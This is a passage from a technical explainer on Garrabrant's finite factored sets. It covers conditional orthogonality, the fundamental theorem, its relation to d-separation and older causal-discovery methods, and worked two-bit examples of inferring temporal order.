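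X and Y are orthogonal given a variable Z if, for every value z of Z, the history of X given z and the history of Y given z have no factor in common. The factors can be divided between X and Y differently for each value. Suppose a clerk records the results of coins A and B, and tosses a third coin S to decide the order. If S lands tails, the first entry X is the result of A and the second entry Y is the result of B. If S lands heads, the order is reversed. Without conditioning on S, each entry has all three coins in its history. Given tails, the histories of X and Y are {A} and {B}, and given heads they are {B} and {A}. The entries are therefore orthogonal given S, even though A and B can each affect either entry.

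### The theorem and its two directions

A probability distribution factorizes over a factored set if it makes the factors independent. Garrabrant proved in 2021 that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all values x, y and z and every distribution P that factorizes over the factored set. He called this the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. The 2024 paper restates it for random variables on a product space, calls the relation structural independence, and gives a new proof by Mayer.

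It is easy to prove that orthogonality implies independence. Let J be the history of X given z, and K the remaining factors, which include the history of Y given z. Because z is a product, we need only four probabilities:

- a, that the J-values are compatible with both x and z
- b, that the J-values are compatible with z
- c, that the K-values are compatible with z
- d, that the K-values are compatible with both y and z.

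Then P(x and z) = ac, P(y and z) = bd, P(x and y and z) = ad and P(z) = bc. Both sides of the equation equal abcd.

The other direction is hard. Suppose that X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes. We have to show that they depend on separate factors. Garrabrant's proof translates events into polynomials, with one variable for each value of each factor. For two coins, let p₀ and p₁ stand for the values of the first coin, and q₀ and q₁ for those of the second. Each element becomes a product, and each event becomes the sum of its elements:

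| Event | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| **Any result** | (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) |
| **The first coin landed tails** | p₀(q₀ + q₁) |
| **The coins match** | p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ |

The last polynomial can't be written as a product of smaller ones, just as the event isn't a product of separate conditions on the coins. Garrabrant showed that the irreducible polynomials whose product is an event's polynomial correspond exactly to the smallest groups of factors into which the event splits.

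If the independence equation holds in every distribution that factorizes, the corresponding polynomials satisfy it too, because a nonzero polynomial can't vanish throughout an open region. Any irreducible piece of the polynomial for z divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it also divides the left. Like a prime that divides a product, it must divide the polynomial for "x and z" or the one for "y and z". Since this holds for every pair x and y, the piece must divide "x and z" for every x or "y and z" for every y. Otherwise, some x and y would give a pair for which it divides neither. If it divides "x and z" for every x, the corresponding group of factors doesn't help to determine X once z is known, so the history of X excludes the group. The same argument applies to Y, so no group can be in both histories.

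Mayer's proof, in the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives histories a more direct meaning in terms of relevance. A factor is relevant to an event A given C if changing that factor's probabilities alone can change P(A | C). For example, suppose the first coin is fair and the second lands tails with probability q. Given that the coins match, the probability that the first landed tails is q, so the second coin is relevant and therefore belongs in the history.

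Suppose that A and B are independent given C in every distribution that factorizes. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that give C positive probability and differ only in one factor. Their average also factorizes. Applying independence to P, Q and the average leads to

(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) × (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0.

So changing P to Q leaves the probability of at least one of the two events unchanged. A polynomial argument extends this from one change to all possible changes, so no factor can be relevant to both events. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the relevant factors are exactly the history, and in particular that C splits into a product of the relevant and irrelevant factors.

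The 2024 paper adds that orthogonality follows even if independence holds only throughout some small open region of the distributions that factorize. An independence without orthogonality, such as that between the result of one fair coin flip and whether it matches another, is therefore a coincidence that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy. This argument parallels the usual defence of faithfulness in causal graphs and has the same weakness, because some coincidences are common, such as real coins being very nearly fair.

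Both proofs require a finite set. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem also holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values each, but he doesn't expect it to hold for infinitely many factors. For example, with infinitely many coins, "all land heads" and "all land tails" depend on the same coins, so they should not count as orthogonal. But the two events can't both have positive probability, because the coins' chances of heads would have to approach 1 for the first and 0 for the second. An event with probability zero is independent of every event, so the two are independent in every distribution. *Countably Factored Spaces* extends the definitions to a class of infinite spaces but leaves one direction of the theorem unproved. Mayer later published *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces*.

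### Giving up the intersection axiom

Probability, d-separation and orthogonality each give a relation of the form "X is separate from Y given W", written X ⊥ Y given W. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the rules that these relations obey:

| Axiom | Rule | Probability | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetry** | If X ⊥ Y given W, then Y ⊥ X given W | yes | yes | yes |
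| **Decomposition** | If X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W, then X ⊥ Y given W | yes | yes | yes |
| **Weak union** | If X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W, then X ⊥ Z given (Y, W) | yes | yes | yes |
| **Contraction** | If X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W), then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | yes | yes | yes |
| **Intersection** | If X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W), then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | no |
| **Composition** | If X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given W, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | yes |

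Orthogonality satisfies composition, meaning that a variable orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the pair, because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories, even given an event. So no factored set can match all the independences of two fair coins, where the first coin is independent of the second and of whether the two match, but not of both together. Garrabrant admits that the theory has no reasonable way to handle this distribution. He considers this a major obstacle to applying factored sets to probabilities of mathematical statements, where he expects the distribution to appear often.

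Intersection has to be dropped because it can fail when one variable determines another, as with the digits and their mean. A simpler case is a heater's setting X and the room's temperature in Celsius, Y, and in Fahrenheit, Z. Given either reading, the other adds no information about the setting, so intersection would wrongly imply that the setting is independent of the temperature.

In a factored set, fixing Y makes Z constant, so Z has an empty history given Y and is orthogonal to the heater given Y. Without conditioning, the heater and the temperature share a factor, so they are not orthogonal. More generally, Garrabrant proves that X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when Y determines X, so a deterministic relation is a special case of conditional orthogonality.

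Garrabrant and colleagues use this special case to prove that some distributions have a matching factored set but no matching graph. Their variable X₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and X₂ records whether X₁ is positive. X₂ is independent of itself given X₁, but no graph separates a node from itself unless that node is known. This example is weak because many definitions of d-separation apply only to disjoint sets of nodes, and with that restriction the graph X₁ → X₂ fits the distribution.

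The digits, their mean and the noisy light make a better test, especially when the light comes first. D-separation then misses the independence of the mean and the light given the digits. We can build a factored set for this case from four factors: the light, the mean the machine picks if the light is on, the mean it picks if the light is off, and the choice between 01 and 10. They have 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. The relevant histories are:

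| What you know | Variables compared | Histories | Orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | light; mean | the light; the light and both mean factors | no |
| **The digits are 01** | light; mean | the light and both mean factors; none | yes |
| **The mean is 1/2** | light; digits | the light and both mean factors; the choice between 01 and 10 | yes |

The other values of the digits and the mean give the same answers. The factored set therefore captures the independence that d-separation misses, because the definition of history uses the actual function from digits to mean.

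### From a causal graph to a factored set

The factors in a factored set are independent, whereas the nodes of a causal graph usually aren't. To turn the graph X → Y into a factored set, we need independent components that together determine both variables. Garrabrant and colleagues give a construction that works for any causal graph:

1. For each variable and each combination of its parents' values, create a factor with the same possible values as the variable. X has no parents, so it gets one factor. Y gets two, Y₀ for the case X = 0 and Y₁ for the case X = 1.
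2. Take all combinations of factor values. If X and Y have two values each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
3. Read the original variables off the factors. X is its own factor, and Y equals Y₀ when X is 0 and Y₁ when X is 1.
4. Give each factor the matching conditional probabilities from the graph.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that X is 1 half the time and that Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.4 when X is 0. The eight points are:

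| X | Y₀ | Y₁ | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

The probabilities of the two points with X = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and those of the two points with X = 1 and Y = 1 add up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Shah explains the factors with rain and a wet sidewalk. One factor is whether it rains, another is whether the sidewalk would be wet if it rained, and the third is whether it would be wet if it didn't.

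If X is the weather and Y is whether an agent carries an umbrella, the eight points are the cells of the Cartesian frame for an agent who sees the weather. The pair (Y₀, Y₁) is the agent's row, one of four conditional plans, and X is the column. Garrabrant uses conditional orthogonality to define observation in factored sets. An agent observes the weather if its choice is orthogonal to the weather and splits into parts, one for each kind of weather. Each part must be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about, given that the part's weather doesn't occur. Here the parts are Y₀ and Y₁. This definition closely follows the multiplicative definition for Cartesian frames, which divides the agent into a team whose members each matter in only one kind of weather.

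In this construction, a node's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. In the example, X has one factor in its history and Y has all three, so X is strictly before Y. In any graph, one node is strictly before another exactly when it is that node's ancestor.

Conditional orthogonality also reproduces d-separation. For the three kinds of junction, with two-valued variables A and B and a middle variable M, the histories of A and B are:

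| Junction | M unknown | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain**, A → M → B | {A} and {A, M₀, M₁, B₀, B₁} | {A, M₀, M₁} and {B₁} |
| **Fork**, A ← M → B | {M, A₀, A₁} and {M, B₀, B₁} | {A₁} and {B₁} |
| **Collider**, A → M ← B | {A} and {B} | all six factors and all six factors |

The histories overlap exactly where the junction is open. In the collider, A and B have one factor each, and M has four, one for each combination of values of A and B. Learning the value of M links all six factors.

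To derive the classical theorem about d-separation, we need this agreement for every graph, and we need every distribution that factorizes over the graph to come from one that factorizes over the factored set. The construction guarantees the second. (Garrabrant and colleagues state that it comes from exactly one. This fails if X is always 1, because Y₀ could then have any probabilities, but the derivation doesn't require uniqueness.) Given both facts, the fundamental theorem implies that two sets of nodes are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that factorizes over the graph.

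The 2024 paper's proof that d-separation and orthogonality agree uses the classical theorem, so using that result to derive the classical theorem would be circular. A direct proof is possible, according to the paper. In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer also reports a proof that the two relations are equivalent.

One half has a short direct proof. Suppose a set L d-separates X from Y. We keep only X, Y, the variables in L and the ancestors of all these, and link two variables outside L if one is a parent of the other or they have a child in common. By a standard result about causal graphs, no chain of links connects X to Y, so the variables outside L fall into two groups with no links between them, one containing X and the other Y. No variable we kept can have parents in both groups, because parents of the same child are linked. We can therefore assign each variable's factors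 to one group or the other. The event that L takes given values is then a product of separate conditions on the two sets of factors. X depends on one set and Y on the other, so they are orthogonal given L.

The factored set is much larger than the graph. In the pavement example, the graph has five nodes and five arrows, while the factored set has 11 factors and 2¹¹ = 2,048 elements. For questions about the nodes alone, d-separation takes far less work.

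### A structural causal model without its graph

As a mathematical object, a factored set can be described as the space of background variables in a structural causal model, with the graph left out. The background variables of a model without loops can serve as factors if they are finite and independent, and the factors of any factored set can serve as background variables. Garrabrant and colleagues point out this analogy.

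Leaving out the graph loses information about interventions. Let U₁ and U₂ be two coins and let X = U₁. In one model, Y records whether X differs from U₂, and in another, Y records whether U₁ differs from U₂. X and Y are the same functions of the coins in both models, so the factored set is the same. But if you force X to be 0, Y becomes equal to U₂ in the first model and is unchanged in the second. In a space built from a causal graph, one can intervene on X by setting all of X's own factors to the chosen value, but only if one knows which factors those are. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* defines interventions for such spaces and proves that they produce the same probabilities as the causal graph.

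The construction from a graph also makes Y₀ and Y₁ independent, which a structural causal model need not do. In the earlier model with a random number U between 0 and 1, Y is 1 when U is below a threshold, which is 0.4 if X is 0 and 0.8 if X is 1. If you observe X = 0 and Y = 1, then U is below 0.4, so Y would certainly have been 1 had X been 1. In the eight-point space, the probability of this is only 0.8, because Y₀ contains no information about Y₁. Both models agree on everything one can observe. We can keep the original answer by using U as a factor with three values (below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.8, and above 0.8), which gives six points instead of eight.

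The sceptic is right about the objects, but the fundamental theorem goes beyond the classical one. In terms of structural causal models, it covers any three functions X, Y and Z of the background variables, whether or not they are nodes in the graph. It gives an exact test for whether X and Y are independent given Z whatever the probabilities of the background variables. Neither version of d-separation can provide this test, because d-separation doesn't use the functions.

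The graph of the clerk's record has arrows from the coins A, B and S to both entries, X and Y. The path from X through A to Y stays open given S, so neither d-separation nor D-separation shows that the entries are independent given S. No rule that uses only the arrows could show this, because the same arrows would fit a clerk who wrote down the same coin twice whenever S landed tails, and those entries would be dependent given S. The fundamental theorem can show it because a factored set includes the functions that determine the entries from the coins.

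### Parallel theories

The axioms for conditional orthogonality are older than factored sets and are usually stated for sets of variables. Garrabrant describes his version as a slight modification that uses partitions instead. It replaces the union with the common refinement and doesn't require the sets to be disjoint. The statistician Philip Dawid made essentially this change in 2001 with separoids. A separoid is a collection of objects, ordered by how much information they carry, in which any two can be combined. Its relation "X is separate from Y given Z" obeys symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction, and X is separate from everything given X. Partitions with conditional orthogonality satisfy all of these rules, the last because a variable has an empty history once you know its value. Garrabrant's theorem about the axioms therefore means that partitions form a separoid that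 also obeys composition. But Dawid's axioms don't involve factors or histories, so they don't yield the fundamental theorem.

Tobias Fritz and Andreas Klingler generalized d-separation using category theory. They draw a causal model as a diagram of boxes and wires, and test for separation by cutting the wires of the known variables and checking whether this disconnects the variables being tested. This resembles splitting an event into a product. Their results cover continuous and deterministic variables, as well as models that record only what is possible. But their variables are wires in a given diagram, whereas Garrabrant's can be any function of the factors. Their main theorem also differs from his, because it gives the condition for a distribution to be compatible with a given causal structure.

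The information dependency models of Benjamin Heymann, Michel De Lara and Jean-Philippe Chancelier, published in 2021, are closer to Garrabrant's approach. They also replace the graph with a product space, following a model of decision-making that Hans Witsenhausen introduced in 1971. They represent each agent's knowledge as a family of events in this space, which amounts to a partition in the finite case. Their separation condition implies conditional independence, and also applies to systems with loops. It replaces Pearl's three rules for calculating the effects of interventions, a subject Garrabrant mostly leaves aside. Unlike Garrabrant's factors, the components of their product needn't be independent, because they include the agents' decisions as well as the sources of randomness.

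Database theory had the product condition itself by the late 1970s. A factored set can be written as a table with one row for each element and columns for the factors and for X, Y and Z. A functional dependency holds when some columns determine another. A multivalued dependency holds when, for each value of Z, every combination of values in one group of columns appears with every combination in the rest. If the same division of the factors works for every value of Z, conditional orthogonality amounts to a multivalued dependency between the two groups of factors plus two functional dependencies, in which Z and the first group determine X, and Z and the second group determine Y. The clerk's record needs a different division for each value of S, which a single multivalued dependency can't express. The 2024 paper cites none of these four lines of work. They anticipate its axioms and its product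 condition, but not the equivalence between conditional orthogonality and independence in every distribution that factorizes.

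## Inferring which variable comes first

Independence in data is evidence of orthogonality, and orthogonality limits which factors two variables can depend on. Together these facts sometimes let an analyst put two variables in order using probabilities alone. Wache (2022), in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, works through an example with two bits, X and Y:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1% | 9% |
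| **X = 1** | 81% | 9% |

X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only about 1.2% of the cases where Y is 0. A causal graph with only X and Y as nodes doesn't determine which variable comes first, since an arrow in either direction fits these probabilities.

Now let Z be the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Z is 0 with probability 1% + 9% = 10%. X and Z are independent. Both are 0 only when the result is 00, which has probability 1% = 10% × 10%, and the other three combinations of X and Z also have the probabilities that independence requires. Y and Z are dependent, since independence would give the result 00 a probability of 82% × 10% = 8.2%.

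A faulty telephone line could produce these numbers. Someone sends a bit X, which has a 90% chance of being 1, and the line has a 90% chance of inverting it, whatever its value. Y is the bit received, and Z records whether the line inverted X.

### From independence to order

Garrabrant defines a model of a set Ω of results as a factored set together with a function f from its elements to Ω. He uses a model instead of factoring the four results directly because the results may leave out relevant details. Several elements can map to the same result, so the factored set can contain hidden structure. Every variable on Ω also gives a variable on the factored set, because one can apply f to an element and then read off the value.

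An orthogonality database records the evidence by listing which variables must be orthogonal in the model and which must not be. The database implies that X comes before Y if X is strictly before Y in every model that satisfies it. One can't check every model, because a database with one model has infinitely many. As Garrabrant points out in the talk that MIRI transcribed, you can always add information to a model that f then deletes.

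For the two bits, a short proof covers every model and requires only two database entries: X is orthogonal to Z, and Z is not orthogonal to itself, meaning Z is not constant. H_X, H_Y and H_Z denote the histories of X, Y and Z in any model that satisfies both.

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H_X is in H_Y or H_Z.
2. H_X and H_Z have no factor in common, so all of H_X is in H_Y.
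3. X and Y together determine Z, so all of H_Z is in H_Y by the same reasoning.
4. Z is not constant, so H_Z contains at least one factor. This factor is in H_Y but not in H_X.

X is therefore strictly before Y. The simplest model has X and Z as its factors, and Y depends on both. Wache rules out two alternatives. If X and Y were the factors, they would be orthogonal, but they are dependent in the data. If the whole result were the only factor, X and Z would share it, but they are independent in the data.

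The proof also shows that Z comes strictly before Y. Rohin Shah therefore describes the problem as finding which of three bits, each the XOR of the other two, derives from the others. The derived bit is the one outside the independent pair.

### One mechanism or two equal numbers

Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose that none is zero. Two non-constant variables can be independent only if every combination of their values occurs. With four results, this requires two variables that each split the results into two pairs. Only X, Y and Z do so, which leaves three possible independences:

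| Equation | Independent pair | Order |
|---|---|---|
| **ad = bc** | X and Y | X and Y before Z |
| **ac = bd** | X and Z | X and Z before Y |
| **ab = cd** | Y and Z | Y and Z before X |

In Wache's example, ac and bd are both 0.0081, and the other two equations fail.

Most distributions satisfy none of the three equations. Take the earlier example in which X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.4 when X is 0. The four probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, so ac is 0.03 and bd is 0.08, and the other equations fail too. A model with a single factor fits these data, and in that model no variable is strictly before another. The argument therefore gives no direction, even if X did influence Y. It fails because the XOR is independent of X only when Y differs from X equally often for both values of X, and here Y differs 40% of the time when X is 0 and 20% of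 the time when X is 1.

This is the weakest point of the inference. The general recipe for turning the graph X → Y into a factored set creates separate factors for what Y would be if X were 0 and what Y would be if X were 1. In that model, Wache's data involve two unrelated mechanisms that both happen to invert X with probability 0.9, and the independence of X and Z is a coincidence. Garrabrant's model has only one mechanism, so the independence requires no coincidence. His reading is simpler, but preferring it depends on a judgement about which equalities need an explanation.

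A process in which Y comes before X can also produce the table. Suppose Y is 0 with probability 0.82, and X is then 0 with probability 1/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1. This process requires finely matched probabilities, since changing the 1/2 to 0.6 would make X and Z dependent, but the data don't exclude it.

The inference thus needs its own form of faithfulness, the assumption that independence comes from structure rather than numerical coincidence. In the 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call a factored space model a perfect map for a chosen family of variables if independence and structural independence agree for that family. Using every partition extends the assumption to all functions of the data, whereas Pearl makes it only for a list of variables. Each added function adds another chance for a coincidence.

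### Fair coins and medians

Two fair coins satisfy all three equations, and no factored set can match that distribution. One fair bit is enough for the same problem. If X is fair and independent of Z, then so is Y, however biased Z is, and the proof then implies that X comes before Y and Y comes before X.

Analysts can easily create this situation. A reader of the talk suggested an example in which X records whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median, so each is 1 for half the population. If the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, height and age are dependent, but the XOR is independent of each. Someone who tested only height against the XOR would conclude that height comes before age. Testing age against the XOR as well gives the opposite order, so the full method would report that no model fits.

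Garrabrant told Filan that his framework and Pearl's both assume probabilities "in general position", with no special coincidences. He admitted that neither allows probabilities such as one half, although a reasoner with no reason to favor either of two outcomes will naturally assign them one half each. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many numbers, so the assumption might exclude every probability a computer could assign.

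Garrabrant suggests fixing this by adding symmetries to a factored set. For five tosses of the same coin, the model would include a rule that any two tosses can be swapped. It would then permit only distributions in which the tosses are independent and have the same bias. He had not worked out how to do inference in such a model, and the theorem linking orthogonality to independence would not carry over straightforwardly.

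### Giving the XOR to a standard algorithm

Standard causal discovery can also find the direction in Wache's example if Z is included as a third variable. X and Z are independent, while Y depends on each of them with or without conditioning on the other, so the algorithm finds the collider X → Y ← Z. This graph matches all the independences among the three variables, even though any two of them determine the third. For these two bits, the gain over Pearl therefore comes from considering their XOR at all. Wache makes the same point and adds that users of causal graphs would not normally have considered Z.

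Giving the standard algorithm every function of the data does not work. Let R be the whole result, and add it to X, Y and Z. R determines X, Y and Z, so each pair of them is independent given R. Any two of X, Y and Z determine R, so R is independent of the third given those two. The algorithm removes an edge whenever some set of other variables makes its ends independent, so it removes every edge and leaves four unconnected variables, although most of them are strongly dependent.

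This difference matters in a longer example of Garrabrant's, which adds a third bit T to the data. T sometimes copies Y and is otherwise 0 or 1 at random. Given Y, T is independent of both X and Z, but without conditioning it depends on them. Garrabrant proves from these facts and the independence of X and Z that X is before Y and Y is before T.

His model has three factors: X, Z and a factor with the values "0", "1" and "copy Y". That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements for only eight visible results. When T equals Y, we can't tell from the data whether T copied Y or got the same value by chance, so the model needs hidden structure.

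The first half of the conclusion follows as before, and it also shows that H_Y consists of exactly the factors in H_X and H_Z. The second half takes a few more steps:

1. Once Y is known, X and Z determine each other. This links all their factors, so the history of X given Y is the whole of H_Y.
2. T is orthogonal to X given Y, so T can depend only on Y and on factors outside H_Y.
3. T is not orthogonal to X, so for some setting of the outside factors, changing Y changes T.
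4. With that setting fixed, T changes whenever Y does, because both have only two values. Every factor in H_Y is therefore also in the history of T.
5. Y does not determine T, so the history of T contains at least one outside factor as well.

Given X, Y and T, a standard algorithm finds the path X – Y – T but can't orient it. If Z is added, the algorithm deletes the edge between Y and T, because X and Z together determine Y, which makes Y and T independent given X and Z. An analyst could work around this by running the algorithm on X, Y and Z to get X → Y, running it again on X, Y and T, and combining the results to get Y → T. Garrabrant's definitions handle all four variables together.

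Garrabrant notes in MIRI's transcript that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that the factored-set method can't. He attributes this to Pearl's extra assumptions about how the world divides into variables.

### Whether XOR is a natural variable

For two bits X and Y, the choice of their XOR, Z, is less arbitrary than it looks, though a sceptic could object that X and Y are measured whereas Z is a mathematical invention. Swapping the names of Y's values only swaps the names of Z's values, and Z is the only variable besides X and Y that splits the four results into two pairs.

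In his reply, Garrabrant goes further and treats naturalness as something to infer. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and separate random processes determine its number and its colour. Call the symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Somebody who grew up with number and grueness as basic concepts would find them dependent, unless the probabilities are special. Taking the XOR of number and grueness would give them colour, which is independent of number. It then follows from the proof that number and colour come before grueness.

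This gives a statistical reason to prefer blue to grue without appealing to what people find natural. Garrabrant told Filan he hoped something similar might help with neural networks, whose individual neurons could be "grue-like" combinations of the concepts a network really uses, but his mathematics doesn't apply directly to networks. The preference for blue has the same limits as the rest of the inference. If number and colour were slightly dependent, as they often would be in practice, no pair would be independent and the argument would give no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

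### Before in what sense

In the talk, Garrabrant uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, but allows that there may be more to say about the difference. One reader responded with an example in which Alice looks at the numbers in three envelopes and Bob looks at the numbers in ten, including Alice's three. Alice might look first and tell Bob what she saw, Bob might look first and tell Alice, or they might never speak. In each case, what Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows, because it depends on only three of the ten envelopes. The order of the histories therefore doesn't show who looked first or who told whom. Garrabrant agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word.

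The two bits have the same ambiguity. Wache checks the result with graphs that contain Z before concluding that X causes Y. Four graphs fit the independences. One is the collider, and in the other three a hidden common cause replaces one or both of its arrows. Y does not cause X in any of them. Wache then argues that a hidden cause of X and Y would have to determine X, so the graph reduces to the collider.

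The reduction works only if an exact copy of a variable counts as the same variable, as it does for Garrabrant. Suppose a hidden coin V determines X, the bit shown on a screen. The line transmits V directly, inverting it 90% of the time, and Y is the bit that arrives. The probabilities are the same as before, and X is still before Y. But tampering with the screen doesn't change Y, so anyone deciding whether to do that needs to distinguish X from V. The conclusion the data support is that Y depends on everything X depends on.

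### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Garrabrant also told Filan that a factored set can serve as a theory of intervention, because each element is a list of factor values and we can change one value while keeping the others. In the model with factors X and Z, changing X while keeping Z turns the result 01 into 10.

The question of what would have happened if Y had been 0 is harder to answer. Starting from 01, one can make Y 0 by changing X, which gives 10, or by changing Z, which gives 00. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if knowing its value is the same as knowing the values of all the factors in its history. X and Z are counterfactable, but Y is not, so the question about Y has no single answer. Pearl's intervention would set Y to 0 and leave X and the state of the line unchanged. No element of this factored set represents that outcome, because Z is by definition the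 XOR of X and Y.

A weaker notion is enough for many practical questions. Y is counterfactable relative to another variable W if, once Y is known, the factors in Y's history give no further information about W. In the example with the third bit, T depends on X and Z only through Y. Changing Y therefore has the same effect on T whether one does it by changing X or Z, so one can ask how T would respond to a different Y. Garrabrant suggests that this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. These definitions all start from a known factored set, so they don't give the effect of an intervention when the analyst has inferred only that X is before Y.

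### Older methods for two variables

MIRI's transcript contrasts Garrabrant's result with Pearl's method, which needs at least three variables to infer a direction, but researchers had already been inferring directions from two variables for years. In an additive noise model, which Patrik Hoyer and colleagues extended to nonlinear relations in 2008, the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, Y = g(X) + N. The analyst fits such a model in each direction and checks whether the remaining noise is independent of the supposed cause. If it is independent in only one direction, the analyst infers that direction.

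Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf later adapted the method to discrete variables, including those whose values wrap around like the hours on a clock. With only two values, addition that wraps around is XOR. The noise N in Y = X + N is then Z = X XOR Y, so the test is whether X is independent of Z. Wache's example uses this test, which was available about ten years before Garrabrant's talk.

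Factored sets add a more general justification. The proof from histories shows that X is before Y in every model in which X and Z are orthogonal, however many hidden factors the model has. The same proof also explains much of the additive noise method, in which Y = g(X) + N. X and N determine Y, and Y and N determine g(X), so if N is orthogonal to X, then g(X) is before Y. If g is also one-to-one, then X is before Y.

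The older work also shows why one might not want to consider every function of the data. Suppose X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation 0.6. Then Y − 0.6X is independent of X, and X − 0.6Y is independent of Y, so the proof from histories would put each variable before the other. Researchers on additive noise recognize this case as an exception to their method, and they avoid many similar cases by allowing only noise that is added.

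Allowing every function brings those cases back. For any continuous X and Y, the percentile of X among observations with the same Y is independent of Y by construction. Likewise, the percentile of Y among observations with the same X is independent of X. If higher values of one variable consistently go with higher values of the other, these percentiles can be used to argue for both orders. A finite set with generic probabilities has no such exact independences, but a finely divided one has many approximate ones. Extending the method to continuous data would therefore require some limit on which functions count. Garrabrant suggested to Filan, for a different reason, that the theorem for infinite sets might need partitions of a certain shape.

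Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that is closer to the two-bit argument. They credit the paper with inferring causes from the independence of functions of variables, but note that it covers only two binary variables and offers no general model. Lee and Spekkens limit the number and size of the hidden variables and use algebra to find equations, of the same kind as ac = bd, that the observed probabilities must satisfy.

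Garrabrant proposes a similar use of equations as future work. A model with n two-valued factors has n adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over m results has m − 1. If m is greater than n + 1, the model can produce only some of the possible distributions. Two factors and four results leave one equation, which is ac = bd when the factors are X and Z. With more factors, we might be able to infer an order from the equations even when no variables are independent. This could matter a great deal, because a random map from a large factored set to a small set of results will probably leave no useful independences among the results.

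### Infinite histories

The proofs take unions and intersections of histories, but with infinitely many factors a variable may not have a history. Suppose we toss infinitely many coins and ask whether only finitely many land heads. Any set of coins that leaves out only finitely many is enough to determine the answer. No coin belongs to all such sets, so there is no smallest set, and the variable has no history.

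Garrabrant considers three ways out:

- Call two variables orthogonal if separate sets of factors determine them, and define "before" from orthogonality without using histories.
- Define the history as the factors that all sufficient sets share. The question about the coins then has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself, as if its answer were fixed in advance. Oddly, this agrees with a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov, by which the answer has probability 0 or 1 whenever the tosses are independent.
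- Merge the factors into finitely many groups, and call two variables orthogonal if they are orthogonal after some such merging.

He prefers merging because he expects it to preserve the axioms of conditional orthogonality. Infinite sets are attractive partly because they could model continuous time, in which there is always another moment between any two. A causal graph relies on each node having immediate parents, but the relation "before" doesn't require immediate predecessors.

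### Algorithms and data

Even for finite sets, inference had not gone beyond worked examples. Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that he had only a couple of proofs of concept. The 2021 paper leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a given database. One can show that an order doesn't follow by finding a model that fits the database but lacks that order. To show that an order does follow by searching through models, one would need a limit on the size of the models to check, and Garrabrant had none. One could instead search for proofs like those above, but he didn't know whether this could be efficient.

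The 2021 and 2024 papers contain no inference algorithm, complexity bound, finite-sample test or application to real data. In April 2026, LessWrong's list of posts on factored sets included introductions, toy examples and a reformulation, but none of the titles referred to an algorithm or a data set. That doesn't rule out unpublished work or work published elsewhere by late 2026.

The number of candidate variables is an obstacle. The four states of two bits have 15 partitions. The eight states of three bits have 4,140, which gives more than eight million pairs of partitions before any conditioning. Garrabrant pointed out to Filan that ten two-valued variables give 1,024 possible worlds and vastly more partitions.

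Orthogonality judgments could also come from data. Garrabrant advised Filan to treat variables that look independent in a large sample as orthogonal, and to watch for contradictions. He thought this made most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times". Suppose that X and Y are bits and Z is whether they match. If X is 0 with probability 0.51 and Y differs from X in 20% of cases, independently of X, then X is independent of Z and comes before Y. Y is not independent of Z, because Y is 0 in 51% of the cases where the bits match and in 49% of the others. A conventional test at the 5% level would need about 30,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With a few hundred, both bits would usually look independent of Z, and the database would be contradictory.

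## What others have done with the two frameworks

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant said that success would mean finding collaborators and having a decent-sized group of people on LessWrong and its sister site for AI safety research using frames as readily as the usual model of an agent with inputs and outputs. He called this doing "normal science" within the paradigm. Few people took up frames. The opening post received 157 points from readers' votes and the other eleven posts received between 20 and 62, which suggests that many people read the idea and skipped the mathematics.

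### Adding probabilities to a frame

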